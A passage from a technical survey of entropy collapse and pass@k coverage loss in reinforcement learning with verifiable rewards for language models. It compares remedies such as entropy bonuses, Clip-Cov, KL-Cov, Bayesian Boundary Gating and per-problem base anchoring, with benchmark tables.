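Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, work out the direction for a single sampled token. A token counts as likely here, roughly, if its surprisal $-\log \pi(a)$ is below the entropy of the distribution it came from:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
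|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four cases occur in every batch, so the net change in entropy depends on their totals. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* estimates those totals for GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it during the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped from about 0.25 to near zero. A few tokens contribute a disproportionate share of the effect. At the first step of training, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance.

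### The entropy-performance curve

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 open base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus to slow the loss of entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so performance improved very little in the last two-thirds of training.

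When they plotted validation accuracy $R$ against policy entropy $H$, a curve with two coefficients fitted each run closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each position. It cannot fall below 1, so accuracy cannot rise above $b - a$, the value the curve reaches at zero entropy. For example, with the invented values $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, the model scores 24% at an entropy of 0.5, 39% at 0.25 and 50% at zero. On this account, accuracy rises only as entropy falls, so further training cannot raise it once entropy reaches zero.

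Within the survey, Cui and colleagues used the curve to predict the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over 200 training steps from only the first 36 steps before them. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers took to mean that the coefficients reflect the model and the data rather than the algorithm.

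A good fit between entropy and accuracy does not show that one causes the other. In these runs, entropy falls quickly and levels off, while accuracy rises quickly and levels off, and any two quantities that change this way give a smooth curve when plotted against each other. A better test is to change the entropy and see whether accuracy follows. Cui and colleagues did this with the methods described below and saw no relationship between the entropy level they set and performance. They also warn that the curve may not be universal, because other teams have seen different patterns with other models and with training data that the current policy didn't generate.

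Theory gives a reason to expect some kind of plateau. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a softmax policy, the length of the expected reward's gradient is at most twice the entropy, summed over the whole response. The bound is loose in the three-answer example, where the gradient has a length of 0.28 and the limit is 1.80. But as entropy goes to zero, the gradient must too, even if the model has settled on something wrong. Shen's example is a model that has learned the required answer format but gets stuck giving incorrect answers. The bound explains why learning stops at low entropy, but it doesn't determine the accuracy at which learning stops.

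Evidence from 2026 counts against a fixed ceiling. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* compares ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates from each batch of rollouts, with a strictly on-policy version that made one. Entropy fell to near zero in both, along almost the same path. But the on-policy version averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with both models tested, while ordinary GRPO averaged 45.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 44.8% with Qwen3-4B-Base. If the curve depended only on the model and the data, equal entropy should have meant equal accuracy. The on-policy runs also used a learning rate almost three times as high, which confounds the comparison, and the paper did not refit the curve. Still, the gap of about five points is several times the prediction error in the original survey.

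In other recent work, Chen and colleagues take the curve as given and cite it to support schedules that keep entropy high early in training and lower it later. Verma (2026) is more cautious and, in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends fitting entropy against reward only within one family of runs. Sustained entropy was below 1 in one of Verma's families and as high as 3.84 in another, on a different task, so a ceiling estimated from one would not apply to the other.

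### Rewarding entropy directly

An obvious remedy is to add a multiple of the entropy to the objective. This entropy bonus is standard in robotics and games, but in language models it has proved hard to tune. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried five while developing the Skywork reasoning models, starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model partway through its training:

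| Coefficient | Cui and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Little effect | Entropy still fell towards zero |
| 0.0005 | Not tried | Entropy eventually shot up |
| 0.001 | Little effect | Entropy eventually shot up |
| 0.005 | Entropy held steady | Entropy eventually shot up |
| 0.01 | Entropy shot up | Entropy shot up fastest |

When entropy rises sharply, the model spreads probability over so many tokens that its output stops making sense. The one setting that worked for Cui and colleagues gave no better accuracy than the other runs. They also tried a KL penalty towards the reference model, which kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

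The right coefficient also depends on the training data. When He and colleagues ran the same configuration, with a coefficient of 0.001, on two mathematics datasets, entropy fell steadily on one and rose steadily on the other. In an earlier experiment, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse and improved test scores, but the same value later ruined the run in the table.

They adjusted the entropy bonus's coefficient during training. The trainer sets a target entropy of 0.2. After each step it raises the coefficient by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and lowers it by the same amount if entropy is above, and it applies the bonus only when entropy is at or below the target. This kept entropy from falling much below 0.2 while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving. With four updates per batch, collapse stopped and test scores improved, but entropy remained unstable. He and colleagues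 suspect that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens, since it covers the entire vocabulary.

Shen's analysis supports that suspicion. A policy has maximum entropy when every token is equally likely, so the bonus pulls the model towards choosing at random from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 tokens, almost all of them wrong in any given context. Shen proves a bound in which the possible harm from the bonus grows with the length of the response, the size of the vocabulary and the rarity of good responses. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but not when only one was. Shen's alternative computes entropy over the model's most probable tokens only and adjusts the coefficient as training proceeds.

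More entropy does not guarantee more solved problems, either. In the benchmark comparison above, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.5% to 47.8%, but its pass@32 on the 2024 AIME fell from 59.8% to 50.1%. Pass@32 also fell on the three other benchmarks tested.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Other remedies change which updates the trainer allows. GRPO's clipping rule normally stops increasing a token's probability once it has grown by 20% within a batch. A token at 1% can therefore reach only 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't hit the limit because it would have to reach 108%. The rule limits increases for the rare successful tokens that would raise entropy. A popular modification, Clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 28%.

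Since clipping matters only when the trainer reuses a batch, another option is to make a single update per batch. He and colleagues found that this slowed the loss of entropy considerably. With two or four updates, entropy soon fell very low and test scores stalled, while the single-update run improved more slowly but finished higher. Larger batches and groups made little difference. GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to contradict this, since entropy collapsed almost identically with one update per batch and with eight. The disagreement might be because He and colleagues started from a model already trained to write long reasoning, or because their learning rate was about a third of the one in the single-update run that collapsed.

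Cui and colleagues target the small group of tokens that lower entropy the most. For each token in a batch, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those whose product is between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps every token in the update but, on the tokens with the highest products, penalises the policy for moving away from the one that produced the rollouts. The penalty applied to 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

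The table gives the averages that Cui and colleagues report over seven mathematics benchmarks, followed by results from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, which tested the same methods again on six:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, original test | Qwen2.5-32B, original test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, retest | Pass@32 on the 2024 AIME, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
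| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | – | – | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| Entropy flow balancing | – | – | 52.4% | 62.4% |

In the original test, the gain was modest for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 21.8% to 36.8% with KL-Cov. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it stayed more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The retest confirms the advantage over ordinary GRPO. It also shows that making one update per batch achieves nearly the same accuracy without preserving any entropy, so part of the benefit may have little to do with exploration.

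The effect on coverage is smaller still. Neither method changed pass@32 on the 2024 AIME by as much as one point, and one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. On the 2025 AIME, they gained two or three points. The method in the last row, which is new in the retest, strengthens updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the estimated total increase and decrease cancel. It had the best accuracy and pass@32, but its lead over single-update GRPO on the 2024 AIME is equivalent to about a third of a problem.

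### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

A model can lose much of its variety before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually train it first on worked solutions, and often choose the checkpoint with the best single-attempt accuracy as the starting point. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this habit on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They trained the model on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then gave every version the same 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The results are averages over three random seeds:

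| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the best accuracy beforehand did worst under reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. If a problem has a success rate of $p$ and a group contains $g$ independent rollouts, then

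$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward variance}] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}, \qquad \Pr(\text{all rewards equal}) = (1-p)^g + p^g$$

With groups of eight, a success rate of 18.7% leaves 19% of groups without a learning signal, and a rate of 8.3% leaves half without one. In one run of the most heavily trained version, pass@1 fell to 2.0% by step 200. At that rate, 85% of groups would have no learning signal.

These shares are exact only if every problem is equally hard, and when success rates vary the true share is higher. A model with 19% average accuracy gets no signal from any group if it always solves 19% of problems and never solves the rest. Low entropy pushes a model in that direction, because near-identical rollouts tend to succeed or fail together. The overtrained version had not gone that far before GRPO started, since its pass@64 was about 90%, like that of the other four, and it could still solve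 most problems occasionally.

Vanishing variance is a better explanation for the model's failure to recover than for its original decline, because groups without a learning signal cannot by themselves lower accuracy from 19% to 2%. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) and leftover optimiser momentum damaged the model further after the signal disappeared, but they did not test this separately.

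One repair that Aphale and Liu tried casts doubt on this explanation. To restore entropy, they retrained the most heavily trained version with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the rest of the vocabulary. Pass@1 before GRPO jumped to 60.0%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 21.4%, the worst result in the study. If every problem had a 60% success rate, fewer than 2% of groups would lack a signal, so something other than a shortage of reward variance probably started the decline. They point out that label smoothing adds probability to tokens whether or not they lead to correct solutions, which is also Shen's objection to the entropy bonus. A KL penalty didn't help either, and lowered the peak for both the lightly and the heavily trained versions.

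The size of the effect depends on the evaluation. The peak figures come from 20 samples on each of 40 problems. With 128 samples per problem after training, pass@10 was 59.7% for the lightest version and 55.3% for the heaviest, a much smaller gap than in the peak figures, and all five versions scored lower than they had before GRPO. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, didn't collapse. It started with pass@1 between 35% and 41%, far above the 8.3% threshold, and every version improved slightly. Its most heavily trained version had an entropy of 0.185, close to that of some Qwen versions that did badly, so low entropy was a warning sign only when the success rate was also low.

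The same loss of signal can develop during reinforcement learning. Verma describes training a 4-billion-parameter search agent, a model that queries a search tool several times before answering. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Rollouts in the same group became similar, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled without any crash or error.

Verma tried the remedies in turn in the next four versions. With an entropy bonus, the agent either collapsed again or became incoherent, depending on the coefficient. Clip-higher alone delayed the collapse. Clip-Cov combined with Clip-higher kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 up to step 750, and accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by a further 5.6 and 8.4 percentage points over the last 250 steps. But each set had only about 36 questions, so the margin of error was around 16 points. When Verma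 re-tested the agent on 500 questions, its score on one set dropped from 66.7% to 55.6%, though this version still ranked first among the five.

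## Higher first-try accuracy with fewer solvable problems

Suppose a model faces ten problems. It solves five of them in half its attempts and the other five in 2% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 0.26. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on the first five to 0.9 and lowers it on the other five to zero. Pass@1 climbs to 0.45, but pass@256 drops from about 0.997 to 0.5:

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
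|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With four attempts per problem, the untrained model already solves more problems than the trained one. Losing the five hard problems barely affects average accuracy, because they contributed only one of the original 26 percentage points, though they made up half of the coverage. A verifiable reward measures pass@1, so the training reward would rise throughout. The trained model no longer solves half the set, which is a greater loss than dropping one of two correct methods for a problem it can still solve.

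### Where the pass@k curves cross

Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in models released by other teams and in models they trained themselves. In mathematics, they compared four open base models, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, with versions trained with GRPO. They also tested two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. In programming, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 coding problems and the larger DeepCoder-14B. For visual mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on the MathVista and MathVision benchmarks, excluding multiple-choice questions.

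In all three areas, the trained models led at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. In mathematics, this usually happened within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k=128$. Even the stronger trained models' lead of nearly 30 points on the 2024 AIME disappeared with enough attempts.

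Their olympiad-level run, introduced earlier, shows when the coverage went. They tested the model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 held-out problems from the same source and on the easier benchmark MATH500:

| Training steps | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
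| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, while held-out coverage fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 3.2 points and coverage fell 4.4 points. On MATH500, the model at step 150 had slightly higher coverage than the base model. Models trained with three of the five other algorithms tested also matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% coverage on the held-out problems. The paper's claim that base models "consistently" win at large $k$ is therefore too strong for short runs.

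The problems a trained model could solve were mostly a subset of those its base model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model could no longer solve four that the base model could, and it could solve one that the base model couldn't. On Minerva, training left more problems with success rates near 100% or at zero, and fewer with rates of 10% or 20%.

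### Checks on the reasoning

A high pass@k in mathematics could reflect lucky guesses, since a faulty argument sometimes reaches the right number, and a model with more varied answers gets more chances to be lucky. Programming is less exposed to this, because guesswork almost never passes a full set of unit tests. For the other tasks, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%:

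| Test | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| 2024 AIME, guessable problems removed | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These counts are small, but guessing doesn't appear to favour the base model.

The team also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable of its own. This supports the view that training selects from existing solutions, but two problems are a small sample. Perplexity could also easily miss a new idea, because a single decisive step with a probability of one in a million raises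 the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%.

Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike models trained with RLVR, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Distillation can expose a model to solutions it might never have sampled, while ordinary RLVR can reward only what the model itself produces.

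### KL penalties and temperature

Changing the training procedure did not remove this trade-off. Six algorithms gave similar results, and each trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from eight to 32 improved pass@128 somewhat, but the base model still solved more problems when given enough attempts. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

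The KL result is surprising because, in theory, the optimal policy under such a penalty has a higher pass@k than the reference model on every training problem. But a coefficient of 0.001 is very weak, and a finite training run on a few rollouts may not reach that policy. The experiment tested only one coefficient, so it provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explains the lost coverage. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the next-token probabilities, so they raised it for the trained model until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, another competition benchmark, this required raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so falling entropy explains at most part of the loss.

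One possible reason is that temperature adds randomness at every token, while the choices that matter may be concentrated at the start. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined models trained on a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. To distinguish between starting a family of solutions and completing one, the study supplied opening moves that the model no longer chose for itself. It found that the narrowing occurred mainly at the opening. If this holds more widely, models can still solve some of the lost problems when given the right first step. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues similarly varied the first tokens of each solution and recovered part of the coverage lost in supervised training.

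### Training on problems already solved

Two explanations from 2026 ask which training problems cause the damage. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from how quickly pass@k saturates. If a problem has success rate $p$, the value of a small increase in that rate is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

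For $k=256$, the derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$ is 256 when $p$ is zero and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p$ is one in eight. If one of eight sampled rollouts succeeds, the estimate of $p$ is one in eight, which implies a pass@256 within $1.4\times10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can barely raise its pass@256, and each update still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. If overtraining means training on a problem whose pass@256 has almost no room to rise, most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining.

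The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data (epochs). Over the run, the share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at around 72%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

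Late training explains only part of the loss. The base model's pass@256 on the same two benchmarks averaged about 79.7%, so roughly half of the loss had occurred by epoch 5, while accuracy was still improving. The saturation argument also relies on a rough estimate. A problem with a true success rate of 1% produces at least one success in 7.7% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. More importantly, the formula treats each problem in isolation, so it shows only that an update on a solved problem can't raise that problem's pass@256. The effect on other problems depends on what they have in common with the solved one.

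Yuan and colleagues tested which updates cause the harm by training separate models on problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines.

Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group with zero successes. This experiment used rewards of +1 and −1 without normalising them within the group, so eight wrong rollouts still produced an update. The update lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers, and the probability they lose goes to everything else the model might write, including rare correct solutions.

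### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Yuan and colleagues turned the argument into a training rule. Bayesian Boundary Gating estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and scales its update accordingly. It starts from a uniform prior, in which every success rate is equally likely, and updates it after seeing $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts. The weight is the average of the derivative above over the resulting distribution:

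$$u(m;n,k) = k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

With $n=8$ and $k=16$, the setting they used, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. One success gives 2.1, two give 0.66 and three give 0.19. From four successes upwards the weight is so small that the trainer skips the problem. The method also gives correct rollouts only 0.3 of their normal weight, a modification from earlier work. The table compares it with that earlier method alone, both for the full 20 epochs and with an early stop. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256:

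| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% / 96.2% | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
| Reduced weight on correct rollouts, 20 epochs | 76.5% / 94.4% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0% / 96.6% | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 9.1% / 53.3% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% / 96.6% | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

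Ordinary GRPO's coverage ended 3.2 points below the base model's on MATH-500 and 6.6 points below on the AIME. The new method kept pass@256 at or above the base level on all four benchmarks but gave up one or two points of pass@1 on three of them. On the first three benchmarks, it mainly prevented a loss in pass@256, gaining at most 0.4 points over the base model. Its ten-point gain on the AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. All figures come from one run per method on one 7-billion-parameter model.

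Stopping training after five epochs recovered much of the same coverage without a new algorithm. A developer who already tracks validation accuracy could do this with no extra work.

### Rare correct solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates the loss in a particular class of problems, those that the base model can solve but rarely does. If $w$ is the probability that one rollout is correct and a group has $G$ rollouts, the probability that the group contains no success is

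$$(1-w)^G$$

For groups of eight this gives:

| Probability of a correct rollout | Groups with no success |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

Updates on easier problems change parameters the model also uses for harder ones, and they keep making its preferred approaches more dominant. A rare solution to a hard problem can therefore become even rarer before it ever appears in a group. Groups with only wrong answers don't cause this themselves, because GRPO doesn't reward those answers.

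This account depends on timing. If a 1% success rate stayed constant over 20 passes with eight rollouts each, the chance of never seeing a success would be only 20%. When just one of the eight rollouts succeeds, GRPO gives it a large advantage of +2.65. The rare solution must therefore fade early, or successes must be too infrequent to offset the drift. Zhou models the endpoint by assuming that training commits to the wrong approach when $w$ is below some threshold. He did not track the process across successive checkpoints, so the proposed order of events remains a hypothesis.

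The account does predict where losses occur, and this can be tested. Zhou sorted problems by the base model's success rate. Problems above 60% count as easy, and those between 10% and 60% as reachable. "Boundary" problems are below 10% but have a pass@256 above 40%, which corresponds to a success rate above about 0.2%. Problems with lower success rates count as out of reach. After GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on the boundary problems averaged 39 points lower than the base model's over three training runs. Entropy on those problems fell to 19% of its original level.

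### Per-Problem Base Anchoring

In Zhou's remedy, before training on a problem, the trainer samples eight solutions from a frozen copy of the base model. If none is correct, the trainer protects the problem by replacing the reward objective with a KL penalty that holds the policy close to the base model on that problem. Otherwise, it uses ordinary GRPO. It repeats the check every 100 steps because a single draw of eight is noisy. About 70% of problems ended up protected.

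Over three runs, this raised pass@1 on held-out competition problems to 29.0%, against 25.1% for GRPO and 10.2% for the base model. Pass@256 reached 73.0%, against 68.3% and 69.1%. Zhou compared the method with simpler alternatives in single runs:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 points |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 |
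| KL penalty of 0.035 on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Leaving the protected problems out | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| Per-Problem Base Anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Early stopping again did well, with the same accuracy as the full run and better coverage. Leaving out the protected problems beat GRPO on both accuracy and coverage, so part of the benefit comes from not training on them. The uniform KL penalty improved coverage here, while the much weaker one used by Yue and colleagues reduced it. Only the anchoring method avoided a loss on boundary problems.

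Some of Zhou's problem-level counts may be inconsistent. He reports that GRPO lost 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and that anchoring cut this to 91. But his appendix gives the losses across all problems as 201 and 73, and these totals can't be smaller than the boundary losses if both counts cover the same set of problems. This makes the size of the reduction uncertain but doesn't affect the benchmark results.

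The two remedies also choose training problems in nearly opposite ways. Bayesian Boundary Gating puts most of its weight on problems where eight rollouts contain no success, and skips those the model usually solves. Per-Problem Base Anchoring withholds the reward from problems where eight base-model samples contain no success, and trains on the rest. Both achieve better coverage than GRPO.

Zhou's method works even though it applies the reward almost entirely to solved problems, so training on such problems does not always destroy coverage. A more plausible explanation is that the damage spreads through shared parameters, and that either treatment can counter it on the hard problems. Pushing down wrong answers on those problems keeps the model from settling on them, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The two teams used different base models and training data, so their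 results do not show which treatment is better.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In 2025, Yue and colleagues concluded from the crossing curves of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that the trained model's reasoning capacity "remains bounded by that of its base model". Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude model found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows how far frontier systems have advanced, but not what reinforcement learning contributed to them.

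Testing the claim requires a threshold for calling a problem unsolvable. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, researchers call a problem unsolvable if the base model fails in every one of a fixed number of attempts, often 256. "New ability" then means that training raises the success rate on a problem from well below one in 256 to well above it.

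Yuan and colleagues looked for such changes on three held-out benchmarks with 976 problems. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After two epochs of ordinary RLVR, the trained model solved 70 of these 265 at least once, but by epoch 20 only 38 remained solved. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Overall coverage therefore fell because the losses outnumbered the gains.

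Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a single success among 512 samples is equally likely to fall in the base model's half or the trained model's half, so one new success is weak evidence of a gain. Five successes would all fall in the trained model's half by chance only 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 gains at epoch 20 had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Ordinary training probably made a few problems newly solvable, but the evidence for losses is much stronger.

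The experiment that trained only on problems with zero successes is better evidence that coverage can grow. It does not show that the model acquired solutions it never had, because eight failed rollouts are too few to establish that the model cannot solve a problem. Even a problem with a pass@256 of 99% yields no success in 87% of groups of eight rollouts. Much of the gain may have come from teaching the model to produce rare solutions more often.

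*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how making existing skills more reliable could produce a new ability. Suppose a problem requires 20 steps and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. It gets all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 0.9%. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time and pass@256 is practically 100%. The model can then solve a problem it effectively could not solve before, without having learned any new step.

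The main gap in the overtraining argument is that an update on a solved problem, though it has no value for that problem's pass@256, may strengthen a step that an unsolved problem needs. Because the problems share parameters, training on one can improve performance on others as well as damage it. The dispute is then partly about words, since the same result is sharpening to a researcher who counts only new steps and expansion to one who counts solved problems.

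### What makes expansion possible

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a small artificial game world, whether training established a new behaviour depended on how many groups of rollouts were likely to contain a success that used it. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of such a success, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain one. A run with 1,000 of these groups should then have about eight that contain a success, while a run with 100 has a 45% chance of having none. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could suggest either that training can establish the behaviour or that it cannot. The study could not run the same test on a real pretrained model, because the one it examined did not yet play whole games reliably.

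On this account, a model must sample a correct solution to learn from a problem, but that may not be enough. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that a substantial share of hard problems remained unlearnable even when correct rollouts were present. Updates on these problems had little in common with updates on other problems, and the reasoning in their correct solutions did not generalise, so more sampling would not help.

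Several teams have tried to produce successful rollouts on problems the model fails to solve. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems as simpler variants and raises the difficulty as the model improves. This made up to 18.9% of the hard training problems solvable, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) uses guidance from a teacher and reports that problems with no successful rollouts then become usable for RLVR.

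Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on such curricula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sample each training problem up to 256 times to find the limit of what the model can solve. They then pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve at all, and fine-tune it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20. Next, they train it with GRPO on a mix of hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide a training signal. They run this cycle three times.

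Across five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, pass@256 was 40.0% before training, 26.7% after ordinary RLVR and 52.2% after the curriculum. The base models could not solve 538 problems in total, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved after the curriculum, the trained models must have lost the ability to solve 38 that the base models could solve. By comparison, the ordinary run by Yuan and colleagues gained 38 problems and lost 152.

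Part of the gain may come from better formatting or from finishing within the length limit. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 17.7% pass@1 on MATH500 here, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured for the same base model. The model also learns from worked solutions, so the experiment does not test reinforcement learning alone. Twenty examples per round is very little, but distillation is known to extend coverage, and the main comparison has no version that uses the worked solutions without reinforcement learning.

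The choice of baseline can also make training appear to expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard problems and counted one as solved only if the reasoning was judged sound. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved five with its thinking mode off and 25 with it on. After reinforcement learning, it solved 26 with the mode off. Turning thinking mode on without any training therefore raised the count by 20, nearly as much as the apparent gain of 21 from training. Between training steps 40 and 100, the frequency of correct answers rose from 11.4% to 13.8%, while the number of solved problems hardly changed.

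### Other tasks and longer runs

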